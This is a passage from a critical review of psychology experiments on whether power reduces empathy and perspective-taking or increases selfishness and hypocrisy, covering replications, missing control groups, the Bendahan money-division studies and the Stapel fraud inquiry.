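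They suggest that the task works only when the memory comes easily. A student who struggles to remember a time when she had power over anyone may conclude that she hardly ever has any, and finish the task feeling no more powerful. An experiment on people like her could find no effect even if the theory is right about what power does.

In the most convincing of their four experiments, Lammers and colleagues asked 202 Americans online to recall occasions when they had power or occasions when they lacked it. Some had to recall two occasions and others eight, which is much harder. Among those asked for two, people who recalled having power felt more confident than people who recalled lacking it (5.26 compared with 4.09 on a seven-point scale, d ≈ 1.0). The difference almost vanished among those asked for eight (4.76 compared with 4.62).

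In the other three experiments, the researchers asked people at the end how easy the task had been, rather than controlling its difficulty. One of these again concerned confidence. In another, 146 people imagined that their landlord wanted them out as soon as possible, and said how long they would take to leave. In the last, 100 people rated how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Power made no clear difference on average in either the landlord or the speeding experiment. But among people who had found the memory easy to retrieve, those who had recalled having power said they would take longer to leave and rated speeding as more acceptable.

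These results are a fair warning to anyone who uses the recall task, but they are a much weaker defence of the restaurant study. None of the four experiments measured perspective-taking, so the defence applies to that study only by analogy. It would also require that few participants in Many Labs 3 remembered easily. If feeling powerful had its original effect (d = 0.77) on those who did and no effect on anyone else, they could have made up at most about one participant in eight for the average effect to stay within the interval, at 0.10 or less. Yet in the experiments by Lammers and colleagues, people generally found the task easy, with average ease ratings always above 5 out of 7 when they had to recall a single occasion.

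The average could also be near zero if power had the opposite effect on those who struggled. Lammers and colleagues found hints of this for the landlord and for speeding, but they report that the effect did not systematically reverse.

In the speeding experiment, ease of recall mattered mostly among people who had recalled lacking power. The more easily the memory came to them, the less acceptable they found speeding, by 0.9 points for each standard deviation of ease. Ease made almost no difference among people who had recalled having power. People who recall such memories easily may also differ in other ways, for instance because they have spent more of their lives taking orders. Lammers and colleagues ran the experiment with two and eight memories partly to deal with that problem.

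They use the same experiment to answer the objection that participants guess the purpose and play along. People asked to list eight occasions when they had power have more opportunity to guess than people asked to list two, but they showed the weaker effect. This is a good argument against the simplest version of the objection, but it isn't conclusive, because listing eight occasions is also more annoying, and annoyed people may be less willing to play along. It is also much easier to fake confidence on request than to fake a wrong guess about what a stranger knows.

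### The missing control group

Something similar may have happened in the restaurant study. High-power participants gave the message an average sincerity of 3.74 in 2006 and 3.75 in Many Labs 3. The discrepancy comes from the low-power groups, which averaged 4.84 in 2006 and 3.80 in the replication. If either group in the original study was unusual, it was the students who had recalled lacking power, who were unusually good at remembering what the friend did not know. With 21 people in each of the original groups, their high average may well be due to chance. The two studies also drew on different people, so their averages are only roughly comparable.

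Still, it illustrates a problem with most research of this kind: an experiment with only a high-power and a low-power group cannot show whether power, powerlessness or both caused the difference, however many people take part. Powerful people might average 3.7 and powerless people 4.8. If people who had thought about neither also averaged 4.8, then feeling powerful makes people worse at taking another's perspective. If they averaged 3.7, then feeling powerless makes people better at it and feeling powerful has no effect. An average in between would mean that both feelings have an effect.

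*Low power individuals in social power research* (Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 399 studies of the effects of power, drawn from 153 articles published in psychology, management and marketing journals up to early 2015. Of these studies, 257 (64%) compared high power with low power without a control group. Another 71 compared only high power with a control group, and just 3 compared only low power with one. Only 68 studies (17%) included all three groups.

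They then read how the researchers who had no control group explained their results. In about 53% of these studies, the researchers attributed the difference to high power, though their design could not show that it was the cause. In 6% they attributed it to low power, in 28% to both equally, and in the rest to neither. Acton's saying may have influenced them somewhat, since people who expect power to corrupt will tend to look for the cause among the powerful.

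In the 2006 paper, the two restaurant experiments and the E experiment had no control group. The face-reading experiment did, so it is the only one of the four that could show a change produced by feeling powerful. But it had no low-power group, so it can't show whether feeling powerless would have made people better or worse at reading faces.

When Lind was an inspector, she had a boss to worry about. If powerlessness makes people attentive, her promotion would make her less attentive by removing the boss, but only down to the level of someone with nobody above or below her. Giving her more power after that, even total power, would not reduce her attention further. If power itself dulls attention, more power could reduce it below that level.

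The powerful and the powerless may not always differ from everyone else in opposite directions. Schaerer and colleagues suspected that any unequal relationship makes both sides calculating, so that a boss sees an employee as labour and the employee sees the boss as a salary. They asked 1,800 people online, in two samples of 900, to describe a colleague who was below them, above them or their equal. Half of the participants then said how likely they would be to speak first in three work situations, such as a brainstorming meeting. The other half answered questions about how much they saw the colleague as a means to an end. As one would expect, people who described someone above them were less inclined to speak first. But they saw that person as a means to an end just as much as people describing a subordinate did.

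If researchers had compared only those two groups, they would have found no difference and might have concluded that power doesn't affect whether people treat others as tools. Many Labs 3 has the same limitation. It found that recalling power and recalling powerlessness lead to nearly the same answer about the restaurant message, but it can't rule out that both lead to a different answer from recalling neither. Such a difference would do little to support the 2006 paper, which claimed that the powerful and the powerless differ from each other.

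### Social and personal power

Participants asked to recall having high power may write about social power, such as supervising a new colleague, or personal power, such as earning enough to ignore a father's advice. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel separated the two in their studies. In 2019 Mayiwar and Lai repeated the first of these and found weaker results on stereotyping.

The original researchers disputed the interpretation of the new data in an invited commentary, *Social and Personal Power* (2019). They argue that the replication largely supports them, since recalling social power and recalling personal power again led to different levels of stereotyping and similar levels of approach behavior. They attribute the weaker results to an unreliable measure of stereotyping and add that the data are still consistent with medium-sized effects. The complaint about the measure is reasonable, because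 unreliability tends to shrink a real difference. But the data may be equally consistent with a very small effect, and if the measure is too unreliable to count against their theory, it cannot provide much support for it either.

Other researchers tried to make people feel powerful by having them hold expansive postures ("power posing") instead of recalling memories. Ranehill and colleagues repeated this with a larger sample in 2015 and found no effect on hormones or willingness to take risks. Lammers and colleagues point out that Ranehill's participants held the pose for three minutes instead of one, which may have felt more awkward than powerful.

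## Responses to other people's feelings and pain

Nobody was suffering in the perspective-taking experiments, which involved restaurant reviews and letters on foreheads. Other studies have recorded people's feelings, muscle activity or brain activity while someone else was upset, in pain or just moving. These studies come closer to measuring empathic concern, though some of their measures are further from it than the papers' titles suggest.

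### Listening to a stranger's troubles

Van Kleef, Oveis and colleagues (2008), in *Power, Distress, and Compassion*, seated 118 students face to face in pairs of strangers. Each student spent about five minutes describing something from the past five years that had caused them great pain. About 30% of the stories concerned death or serious illness. Talkers then rated how distressed they had felt, and listeners rated their own distress and compassion. The researchers had measured each student's sense of power beforehand, using eight statements such as "I can get others to do what I want", and did not give anyone power during the study.

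Listeners with a low sense of power felt more compassion when the talker was more distressed, by 0.31 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of distress. Among listeners with a high sense of power, compassion did not rise with distress (the slope was −0.19, which could easily be chance). The slope fell by 0.25 for each extra standard deviation of sense of power (95% interval about 0.06 to 0.44). Listeners' own distress followed the same pattern, but the interval for that result almost reaches zero.

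The powerful listeners had not simply heard milder stories. Two coders who watched the recordings judged that talkers told them slightly more intense ones.

Van Kleef and his co-authors then tested possible reasons for this difference. Powerful listeners started out in a better mood, but adjusting for this did not change the result. They also seemed to judge their partners' distress about as accurately as other listeners did. The correlation between the talker's distress and the listener's estimate of it was 0.22 for powerful listeners and 0.24 for the rest. But powerful listeners were less interested in getting to know their partner. Among the other listeners, the link between the talker's distress and the listener's own feelings disappeared after adjusting for that interest. Van Kleef and colleagues conclude that powerful people notice suffering but are less motivated to respond to it.

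Both steps of this argument are weaker than they look. Correlations of 0.22 and 0.24 mean that the students generally read their partners rather badly, and with about 59 people in each half of the sample, the study could easily have failed to detect a true difference of 0.3. The students also didn't report their interest in their partner until after the conversation. Someone moved by a stranger's story will probably want to know the stranger better, so the compassion may have caused the interest.

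The researchers also recorded a heart measure that tends to rise when people calm themselves. It rose with the talker's distress only in powerful listeners. If these listeners were calming themselves, they must have registered the distress, which would support the motivational account. The researchers call this reading speculative.

More importantly, the study can't show that power caused any of this. Neither student controlled anything the other wanted, and those who say that people generally listen to them may also have more friends and less need of a new one. Van Kleef and his co-authors mention this possibility and call for experiments that assign power at random. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication, although the same group later reported a finding that fits the idea. In *Power gets you high* (2015), they found that powerful people are more inspired by themselves than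 by others.

### A hand squeezing a ball

When people watch someone move, the parts of their brain that would produce the same movement become slightly more active. This is called motor resonance, and Moiseeva and Feurra describe it as an internal simulation of the observed movement. Researchers measure it by holding a magnetic coil over the part of the brain that controls the hand and giving a brief pulse, which makes a hand muscle twitch. Motor resonance is how much bigger the twitch is when the person watches a moving hand than when they look at a cross on the screen.

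Hogeveen, Inzlicht and Obhi (2014), in *Power changes how the brain responds to others*, assigned people to write about having power, about someone having power over them, or about the previous day. Everyone then watched videos of a hand squeezing a rubber ball. Those who had written about having power showed less motor resonance, the activation of a person's own motor system while watching someone else act, than those who had written about lacking it.

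Unlike most such experiments, this one had a neutral group, but it did not settle whether power lowers resonance or powerlessness raises it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head*, the neutral group did not differ significantly from either of the others. Tobore describes the result as linear, with less resonance at each step up in power. The three averages may well fall in that order, but that is weak evidence for a linear relationship when neither step was statistically significant.

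The effect was apparently large. When planning a later experiment, Farwaha and Obhi expected an effect size of d = 1.19, based on earlier work of this kind, including the 2014 study. The Varsity's *Being richer makes us worse people study says* (2014) reports that scientists wanted the experiment repeated with more people.

No direct replication seems to exist. The closest study is a later experiment, *Differential Motor Facilitation During Action Observation in Followers and Leaders on Instagram* (Farwaha and Obhi, 2019), which used the same kind of ball video. People who had more Instagram followers than accounts they followed showed less resonance than people who had fewer (d = 1.15, 95% interval about 0.3 to 2.0). The comparison included only 27 people, after 11 others were excluded, mostly because their muscle signals were unclear. Farwaha and Obhi also measured online popularity rather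 than assigning it, and popularity is closer to status than to power.

Larger experiments found no clear effect of power on a related behavior, people's tendency to copy movements they see even when copying slows them down. Farmer, Carr and colleagues (2016) ran five experiments, reported in *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements*. In the most relevant one, 146 students did the recall task or wrote about the previous day, then lifted one of two fingers when a number appeared. A hand on the screen lifted either the same finger or the other one. A mismatch slowed people by about 52 milliseconds on average, and writing about power made no clear difference to this delay. Farmer and colleagues calculated that their data were about 6.6 times as likely if power had no effect as under the alternative they tested.

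This does not refute the 2014 result, because copying and muscle twitches may depend on different processes in the brain, as Hétu, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Behavioral and TMS Markers of Action Observation Might Reflect Distinct Neuronal Processes*. But if feeling powerful generally made people mirror others less, we would expect it to have some effect on copying.

Even if the 2014 result is right, it doesn't show that powerful people care less. The person squeezing the ball was not in need and did not appear to feel anything. A boxer may closely mirror an opponent's shoulder in order to hit him, and a doctor may be deeply concerned about a patient who is lying still and has no movement to mirror. Farwaha and Obhi equate resonance with sensitivity to other people, but they concede that little direct evidence links it to empathy.

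Some evidence links motor resonance to empathy. In *The social relevance and the temporal constraints of motor resonance in humans*, an experiment on 35 people, resonance appeared when they watched a hand reach towards another person, but not when it grasped an object. The resonance was related to the observers' scores for emotional empathy. A hand squeezing a ball is also acting on an object, so it seems poorly suited to studying concern.

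### Pictures of pain and words about violence

Ma, Wu and Zhang (2019), in *The Role of Social Power in Neural Responses to Others' Pain*, gave the recall task to 40 students at Henan University and analysed data from 38, with 19 in each group. They assigned students alternately to high and low power, which is slightly worse than assigning them at random. The students then looked at pictures of hands and feet in painful or harmless situations while scalp electrodes recorded their brain responses.

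The students' brains responded differently to painful and harmless pictures about a fifth of a second after a picture appeared, and again somewhat later. Power did not clearly change this difference at either point, nor did it clearly change the students' ratings of the pain. On a nine-point scale, the painful pictures scored about 4.5 points above the harmless ones in the high-power group and 4.4 in the low-power group. Students who had recalled having power showed a somewhat stronger early visual response to all the pictures, whether painful or harmless, but this result just missed statistical significance.

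Ma and colleagues conclude that power sharpens early perception instead of reducing empathy, but 38 people are too few to establish this. With 19 in each group, a study would detect a true d of 0.5 only about one time in three, and the researchers admit that their sample was probably too small. Raters also judged how powerful each student's essay sounded, and their ratings were almost unrelated to how powerful the students said they felt (r = 0.08). At least one of these measures is therefore a poor guide to whether the task worked.

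In a conference poster, *Exploring the Effect of Social Power on Empathy for Pain*, Luo and Schnall (2023) report that powerful participants were less empathetic across five studies, and that the effect depended on personality. The abstract gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is hard to know how much this finding should count against the null result.

*The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (Guo and Yun, 2026) reports the largest effects. In its first experiment, 146 Chinese students did the recall task and then rated their empathy at that moment, for example how sensitive they felt to other people's emotions. Those who had recalled having power averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 5.33 for those who had recalled lacking it (d = 1.45).

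The students then sorted words on a computer. People usually sort faster when violent words share a key with unpleasant words rather than pleasant ones, and the size of this gap is meant to measure how negatively they react to violence. The gap was smaller in the high-power group (d = 1.21), but students in both groups still had clearly negative associations with violence.

The empathy result is too large to take at face value. The recall task changed how powerful the students felt by a d of only 0.55, but it changed empathy almost three times as much. That would be surprising if the task reduced empathy only by making people feel powerful. Writing about being at someone's mercy may make people tender for reasons that have little to do with power. Students who had just described ordering somebody around may also have felt that "sensitive" was the wrong answer. There was no control group,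 so the difference could come entirely from the students who recalled lacking power.

In the second experiment, Guo and Yun had 178 students find hidden words in a grid, mostly about power for one group and about helplessness for the other. The effect on reactions to violence was again in the predicted direction but only about a third as large (d = 0.41). It also depended on how much sympathy the students had said, before the experiment, that they generally felt for people in need. The power words had a clear effect on students who reported the least sympathy and almost none on those who reported the most.

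These results do not fully match what amplification theories predict, since power did not make the most caring students react more strongly against violence. Power seemed not to affect them, which would be good news if it held outside a laboratory. The second experiment repeated part of the first but did not measure momentary empathy again, and nobody else appears to have repeated either experiment.

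### When power improves the reading of feelings

In 2009 Marianne Schmid Mast, Klaus Jonas and Judith Hall reported that people with power were better at judging what others felt. To vary power, they had participants play a role with high or low power in one experiment, complete words about power in another, and do the recall task in the third. Two of the experiments also had a control group. Power improved accuracy in all three, according to *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (Bombari, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2013).

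The third experiment is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that power impairs this skill. It combined the recall task with the same test of faces that Galinsky and his co-authors had used in 2006, but produced the opposite result. At least one of the two results must be due to chance or to an unidentified difference between the studies.

Schmid Mast and her co-authors found that feeling respected and proud partly explained the improvement in reading people. Respect is part of status, so some of the benefit may have come from status rather than power. For example, someone might read people better on the day her colleagues applaud her promotion, but lose that advantage once they only fear her.

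Stéphane Côté and colleagues (2011) suggested that the effect depends on the person. In one experiment, they assigned people to high- or low-power roles and had them rate the emotions of people on video. Power had no clear effect on accuracy on average. But across their studies, power strengthened the link between accuracy and a prosocial orientation, meaning a general concern for others. Two of Côté's co-authors, Christopher Oveis and Ilmo van der Löwe, had also worked on the study of strangers' troubles.

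Amie Gordon and Serena Chen (2013) similarly found that, in romantic couples, whether power reduced perspective-taking depended on whether people focused mainly on themselves or on their partner. Studying couples is closer to ordinary life than having people rate strangers on video, though a partner can usually complain or leave. There seem to be no direct replications of the 2009, 2011 or 2013 findings.

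Bombari and colleagues propose that the studies disagree because their tasks require different skills. Mentalizing means inferring what someone thinks from what one knows about their situation. Mirroring means simulating another person's state, as people may do when they unconsciously copy a facial expression. People need both skills in conversation. If power affected the two skills differently, it could improve performance on one task and harm it on another.

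The proposal covers sixteen comparisons of people with more and less power, and for each one the paper lists the skills that the task mainly needed. Grouping the comparisons by skill and result gives these counts:

| Main skill needed | Power reduced accuracy or perspective-taking | No clear effect | Power improved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentalizing | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirroring | 2 | 0 | 1 |
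| Both | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The proposal does not fit these results very well. Both mentalizing tasks come from the 2006 paper, and later repeats found no clear effect. Both conflicting face-reading experiments are in the mirroring row, so the distinction between mentalizing and mirroring can't explain the conflict. Bombari and colleagues also give reasons why power might either increase or decrease mentalizing. For mirroring they lean towards an increase, because powerful people tend to be more expressive, but the ball-squeezing experiment found less motor resonance.

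Six decreases, five increases and five unclear results are roughly what one would expect if the average effect were close to zero, although a simple count ignores the studies' size and quality. The pooled estimate that Bombari and colleagues cite is indeed small, and slightly favours the powerful.

In a role-play by Hall and colleagues, people with power did worse at reading their partners because the partners with less power sent more ambiguous signals. Lind would likewise read applicants less accurately if they smiled at her while worrying about their mortgage, even if she paid as much attention as ever.

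### Ability, motivation or attention

People who respond less to others may have lost the ability, may not want to respond, or may be thinking about something else. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by paying both powerful and powerless people for accuracy. If the powerful then became as accurate as the powerless, they would still have the ability. None of these studies is reported to have done this, although Van Kleef and his co-authors asked listeners to try to understand the talker, and the two groups judged the talker's distress about equally well.

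A loss of ability is the least likely explanation for the laboratory results. A few minutes of writing can hardly destroy a skill, and in Schmid Mast's experiment the same kind of writing improved it. KMUW's *A sense of power can do a number on your brain* (2013) presents the ball-squeezing result as evidence that power fundamentally changes how the brain operates, which it attributes to Sukhvinder Obhi. But if recalling a memory can cause this change, recalling a different one can presumably reverse it. Obhi's co-author Michael Inzlicht argues more plausibly in The Varsity that everyone is capable of empathy and that using it depends on motivation.

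These experiments were too short to detect whether skills decay over years of disuse. Lind might get worse at reading applicants after ten years of not needing to, just as people lose a language they no longer speak.

Inattention alone could explain most of the effects of recalling power. In the finger-lifting experiment, students who had recalled having power responded more slowly overall, averaging 477 milliseconds against 424 in the neutral group. Farmer and colleagues suspect that these students were paying less attention or making less effort. People who watch a hand less closely may also mirror it less.

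Reduced motivation is the explanation with the best direct support, but nearly all of that support comes from the conversations between strangers, where nobody assigned power and the students reported their interest in each other afterwards. This explanation also fits the findings of Côté and of Gordon and Chen, because if power reduces motivation, it should not impair people who already want to understand others. The evidence favours a loss of motivation or attention over a loss of ability, but does not establish that power usually causes either.

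The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If Lind is distracted, a colleague can remind her about the man with the leaking roof. If she has lost the ability, she will need practice and may never fully recover. If she no longer wants to know about him, she needs a reason to, such as a mayor who reads the complaints or a friend whose opinion she values. She could then start caring again immediately, but people who don't care about others rarely look for reasons to start, so the reason would usually have to come from someone she cannot ignore.

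A powerful person who can still respond to other people's feelings could be more dangerous because of it. Van Kleef and colleagues cite research on conflict in which powerful people responded to their opponents' emotions when it served their own goals.

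## Experiments on selfishness, cheating and hypocrisy

For *Does Power Corrupt?* (1972), the psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers on a simulated task. Half of the students had institutional powers, such as changing a worker's pay or firing them, while the others could rely only on their title and persuasion. The workers did not exist, and Kipnis had fixed their output in advance so that both groups of supervisors received the same work.

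Almost all the supervisors who had these powers used them. They also tried to influence the workers more often, rated their work lower and were less interested in meeting them. They tended to think the workers made an effort because of the supervisor's control, not because they wanted to do well.

Some of these results are unsurprising. Supervisors who can offer raises have one more way to try to influence workers, and after raising a worker's pay, they can't know whether the worker would have tried as hard without it. The lower ratings for identical work are harder to explain away and are the study's best evidence of something like contempt.

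But 28 supervisors is a small sample. MacLellan (2013) repeated the experiment as a pilot study in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, a thesis at Saint Mary's University in Halifax, partly to see whether Kipnis's choice of business students had affected the results. Across 28 attempts at leadership, participants rarely used their powers under any condition. The pilot was too small to refute the original, but it suggests that people don't always use power just because they have it.

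### Dividing real money

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) gave students control over other students' money, whereas the supervisors in Kipnis's experiment could not hurt anyone. John Antonakis, who worked on the 2015 study, also wrote the review with Sturm in which they criticize other experiments for using imaginary power and trivial stakes.

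In their first study, they recruited 478 people from classes at a Swiss business school and randomly made 162 of them leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three, and chose once between either three or four ways of dividing money. The followers were in the same room but had no say, and nobody knew who led whom. The researchers gave the options neutral names. These were the payments in points, with 100 points worth $5.60:

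| Option | Leader | One follower | Each of three followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Even split | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Harmful | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very harmful (only for leaders with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

A leader with three followers and all four options gets $12.32 under the default, and each follower gets $10.64. If the leader picks the very harmful option instead, the leader gets $20.72 and each follower gets $7.28. The leader gains $8.40 and the followers lose $10.08 between them, so the group's total falls by $1.68. In every version, the leader gained five points for every six that the followers lost.

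Leaders with three options had an estimated 39% chance of choosing a harmful one if they had one follower, and 61% if they had three followers. With four options, the estimates were 59% and 78%. Because the researchers assigned power at random, selection can't explain these differences.

### What happened over fifteen rounds

The second study bears more directly on whether power changes people, because it followed leaders over time and measured their personalities beforehand. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked 270 students what a responsible leader should choose. About 81% said the default, 16% the even split and 3% the harmful option. The researchers told everyone these results, so leaders who took the harmful option knew they were breaking a rule that nearly everyone, usually including themselves, accepted.

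The researchers analysed the choices of 168 leaders, who each made fifteen decisions in three stages of five. All began with one follower and three options. A randomly chosen 72 received two more followers in the second stage and a very harmful fourth option in the third, while the other 96 kept one follower and three options throughout. The stakes per decision were lower than in the first study. The most harmful option gained the leader $3 and cost each of three followers $1.20.

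| Stage | Change for leaders who gained power | Those leaders: never chose harm | Those leaders: chose harm all five times | Other leaders: never chose harm | Other leaders: chose harm all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 40% | 20% | 50% | 14% |
| 2 | Two more followers | 34% | 25% | 51% | 13% |
| 3 | A fourth option | 22% | 39% | 49% | 15% |

These percentages are estimates from a statistical model. Leaders who gained power became much more likely to choose harmful options, but most of the increase came in the third stage. The change in the second stage, when they only gained followers, was of borderline statistical significance and could be due to chance.

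Leaders who gained power also broke their own rules more often. Among leaders who had not endorsed the harmful option beforehand, 44 of the 94 whose power stayed the same (47%) never chose it in the last two stages. Of the 67 who gained power, 13 (19%) never chose a harmful option.

Leaders whose power stayed the same behaved no worse in the last five rounds than in the first five, although they too had complete control over another person's pay and nobody could punish them or find out who they were. Leaders did behave worse when they received more power. Fifteen rounds is a very short time, but the study provides no evidence that merely holding power over someone makes people steadily worse.

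### The honest leaders

Weeks before the experiment, the students completed a personality questionnaire that included an honesty scale. Bendahan and his co-authors expected power to corrupt mainly the less honest leaders. Leaders who had scored as honest made fewer harmful choices at first, but as their power grew, their harmful choices increased about as much as other leaders' did.

According to the abstract, honesty "did not shield leaders from the corruptive effect of power". This is fair, since the more honest leaders also made more harmful choices over time, but it could mislead, because they still behaved somewhat better than the rest at the end. The correlation between honesty and the number of harmful choices was −0.30 in the first stage and −0.22 in the last.

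Only 72 leaders gained power, so the study could have missed some protective effect of honesty. By a rough calculation from its estimates, any such effect was probably small. Even at the end of the 95% interval that implies the most protection, more power would have affected a leader one standard deviation above average in honesty about 70% as much as an average leader.

This casts some doubt on the hope that a decent person will remain decent in office. It also doesn't fit well with the idea that power amplifies existing traits, which would predict that honest and dishonest leaders move further apart. But honesty is different from kindness, and the researchers did not measure how much the leaders cared about their followers, before or afterwards.

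Testosterone, which the researchers measured in saliva before the experiment, mattered more. They adjusted for sex because the men had over five times as much as the women. Gaining power increased harmful choices among leaders with low testosterone, but it did so more than twice as much among those with high testosterone.

Mead and colleagues (2018) followed this up by proposing that power makes people with high testosterone feel entitled to more. They found that higher testosterone was associated with a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others, according to *Testosterone increases narcissism and corruption among those with power, study suggests* (Dolan, 2018).

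### A changed leader or a bigger temptation

Bendahan and his co-authors believe that power lowers the psychological cost of breaking a rule. They describe a leader's satisfaction U with a simple equation, which in slightly altered notation is:

U = L + g·x − c(p)·max(x − n, 0)

Here L is the money the leader starts with, x is how far the leader tilts the division in their own favour, and g is the money the leader gains per unit of tilt. The norm n is the most tilt that other people find acceptable. Each unit beyond n causes the leader c(p) in discomfort, which the researchers assume falls as power p rises. A leader will exceed the norm once c(p) is smaller than g.

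If this equation is right, a bigger prize should not tempt anyone who has refused a smaller one, because the discomfort grows in proportion to the money. The extra harmful choices would then mean that c had fallen, and so that power had changed the people who held it.

But the discomfort of being a cheat may be the same however much a leader takes. If that discomfort outweighs any gain below 100 points, the leader will refuse the harmful option, which brings 50 extra points, and accept the very harmful one, which brings 150. Marta Lind, the invented head of the permits office, might similarly send back a developer's bottle of wine but accept a holiday, with the same scruples on both days.

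Another problem is that the harmful option in the first study took 60 points from a single follower but only 20 from each of three. Leaders who care about how badly any one person fares would find it easier to choose that option with three followers. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the design by comparing the leader to a politician who takes a little from every taxpayer. The comparison is apt, and it suggests that people with power over millions could do great damage without feeling that they had hurt anyone much.

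The experiment shows convincingly that this kind of power made people behave worse, but it does not show that power changed them. The results fit the pressure explanation, that nearly anyone in the same position would give in to temptation, about as well as they fit the idea that power changed the leaders. The researchers propose a better test that keeps a leader's relationship with one follower the same while adding other followers and options elsewhere. If the leader then began to treat the first follower worse, a bigger temptation could not be the reason. Taking the extra power away would also help, because leaders who were only tempted should go back to their earlier choices.

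### Hypocrisy and the Stapel inquiry

Many of the leaders in the second study broke a rule they had just endorsed. In five experiments with Dutch students, Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky (2010) tested directly whether power makes people hypocrites, meaning strict about other people's conduct and lenient about their own.

In the first experiment, 61 students recalled either having power or lacking it. Half of them then judged how acceptable it is to overstate travel expenses. The others threw two ten-sided dice in private and reported the result, from 0 to 99, as the number of lottery tickets they had won. Honest reports should average about 50, so a group average well above that indicates cheating, though it doesn't identify who cheated. Students who had recalled having power claimed more tickets than those who had recalled lacking it (d ≈ 0.75, assuming equal groups, with an interval from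 just above zero to about 1.5). Among the students who judged overstating expenses, those who had recalled having power were harsher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In the next three experiments, students judged either their own conduct or someone else's. The researchers varied power by assigning roles as prime minister or civil servant in the first, using the recall task in the second and using a word puzzle in the third. The acts judged were speeding when late, leaving extra wages off a tax return, and keeping a stolen bicycle that the thief had abandoned. On a nine-point scale, students who had done the puzzle about power rated keeping the bicycle at 4.4 if they did it themselves and 2.9 if someone else did. Students who had done the puzzle about powerlessness were harder on themselves, rating it 3.2 for themselves and 4.7 for someone else.

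The last experiment, with 105 students, tested whether it matters if people think they deserve their power. Those who recalled power they thought they deserved were again more lenient with themselves than with others (6.9 against 5.1), while those who recalled power they thought they did not deserve were much stricter with themselves (3.9 against 6.0). Lammers and his colleagues conclude that hypocrisy depends on feeling entitled to one's position. If so, hypocrisy is a greater risk in rulers who are convinced that they deserve to rule, as most presumably are.

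The second author, Diederik Stapel, was one of the most prolific fraudsters in psychology. In October 2011, committees at three Dutch universities announced that at least thirty of his journal articles contained fictitious data and that he alone had committed the fraud, according to the University of Groningen's *Diederik Stapel Report* (2011). In their final count, the committees established fraud in 55 of the 137 publications they examined and found serious evidence of it in another 10, according to a letter in *The Psychologist* by their chairman, Levelt (2013). Stapel had 58 retractions by December 2015, according to a Retraction Watch headline in a list compiled at Stanford University.

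The journal has not retracted *Power Increases Hypocrisy*. Joris Lammers, the first author, wrote on his university web page in October 2011 that he had gathered all the data for the articles listed there himself or personally overseen their collection. He had left off one article he was unsure about. Univers' *All research done by Stapel under scrutiny* (2011) compared the page with Stapel's publications and found that the missing article was about power and income, not the hypocrisy paper. *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, an online summary of the research, reports Lammers as saying that the committee cleared the hypocrisy paper. Because that report is second-hand and Lammers has an obvious interest, it is safest to treat the paper as unretracted, with a co-author who vouches for its data.

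The findings would be weak even if the data were honest. Most groups had 10 to 25 people, and many of the important differences barely reached or barely missed statistical significance. Five experiments this small would be unlikely to all work so neatly unless the effect were very large. The paper also has at least one error, because the main test for the bicycle experiment implies 74 participants when there were only 42. In Lammers's later speeding experiment, recalling power made no clear difference on average.

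### Do powerful people stop worrying about their reputation?

Lammers, Stapel and Galinsky also suggest that power makes people less sensitive to disapproval. This is plausible, since people have less to lose from a bad reputation when nobody can punish them. In *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell (2023) tested this idea in three studies, registering their hypotheses and methods in advance and including a control group.

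In their first study, they analysed the answers of 283 university students who had done the recall task or written about an ordinary social interaction. On a seven-point scale, concern about reputation averaged 5.27 among those who recalled having power, 5.37 among those who recalled lacking it and 5.16 in the control group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The recall task did not work. Students who had recalled having power rated their sense of power at 4.50, compared with 4.52 in the control group and 4.64 among those who had recalled lacking it. The researchers suspect that the students hurried, because half of them spent less than about 139 seconds on the task, including reading the instructions. The questionnaire is also more often used to measure how powerful people feel in general, which a few minutes of writing may not affect.

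A second study, which used word puzzles and British participants recruited online, also failed to make people feel more powerful, so neither study properly tested the hypothesis. In the third, a modified recall task did make people feel more powerful, but the researchers still found no evidence that this affected participants' concern about reputation.

In the first study, students who felt more powerful, for whatever reason, were hardly less concerned about their reputation than the others (r = −0.06). If power does make people break rules, it may not be because they stop caring what others think of them. But these students had no real power and would still have to face their friends the next day.

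The failure of the recall task is also a reason to be cautious about other experiments that use it. If researchers find that the task changes behavior but do not check whether it changed participants' sense of power, they may be measuring an effect of something other than power, or no real effect.

### When power does not corrupt

DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* that the effect of power depended on moral identity, or how much being a good person matters to someone. In a laboratory experiment, they had students write about either a time they felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each student could then take up to ten points from a shared pool to improve their chance of winning a prize, but the pool would run out if everyone took too many. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. After writing about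 power, those with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed a similar pattern.

This is almost exactly what amplification would predict, but it seems to contradict the finding that honesty gave leaders no clear protection. Both findings could be right, because the two studies measured different traits. Someone may describe himself as honest on a questionnaire without thinking about honesty very often, whereas a person with a strong moral identity may keep asking what a good person would do. But DeCelles and colleagues changed only how powerful the students felt, while Bendahan and colleagues gave leaders actual control and larger rewards for misusing it. A natural next step would be to measure moral identity and then offer people the $3.

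In *The prosocial side of power*, Tost and Johnson (2019) argue that structural power, or actual control over subordinates, can promote a sense of social responsibility. This supports Tost's earlier prediction that people with real power respond to those who depend on them. The responsibility probably has to be to the people themselves, since Overbeck and Park found that powerful people paid less attention to individuals when their responsibility was to the organisation.

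*Power corrupts, but control doesn't* distinguishes power over other people from control over one's own life. High positions usually bring both, but the paper attributes their antisocial effects, such as aggression and exploitation, to power over others. Tost and Johnson's work would suggest nearly the opposite. The paper's explanation also conflicts with theories such as Fiske's, which attribute most of the harm to independence from other people.

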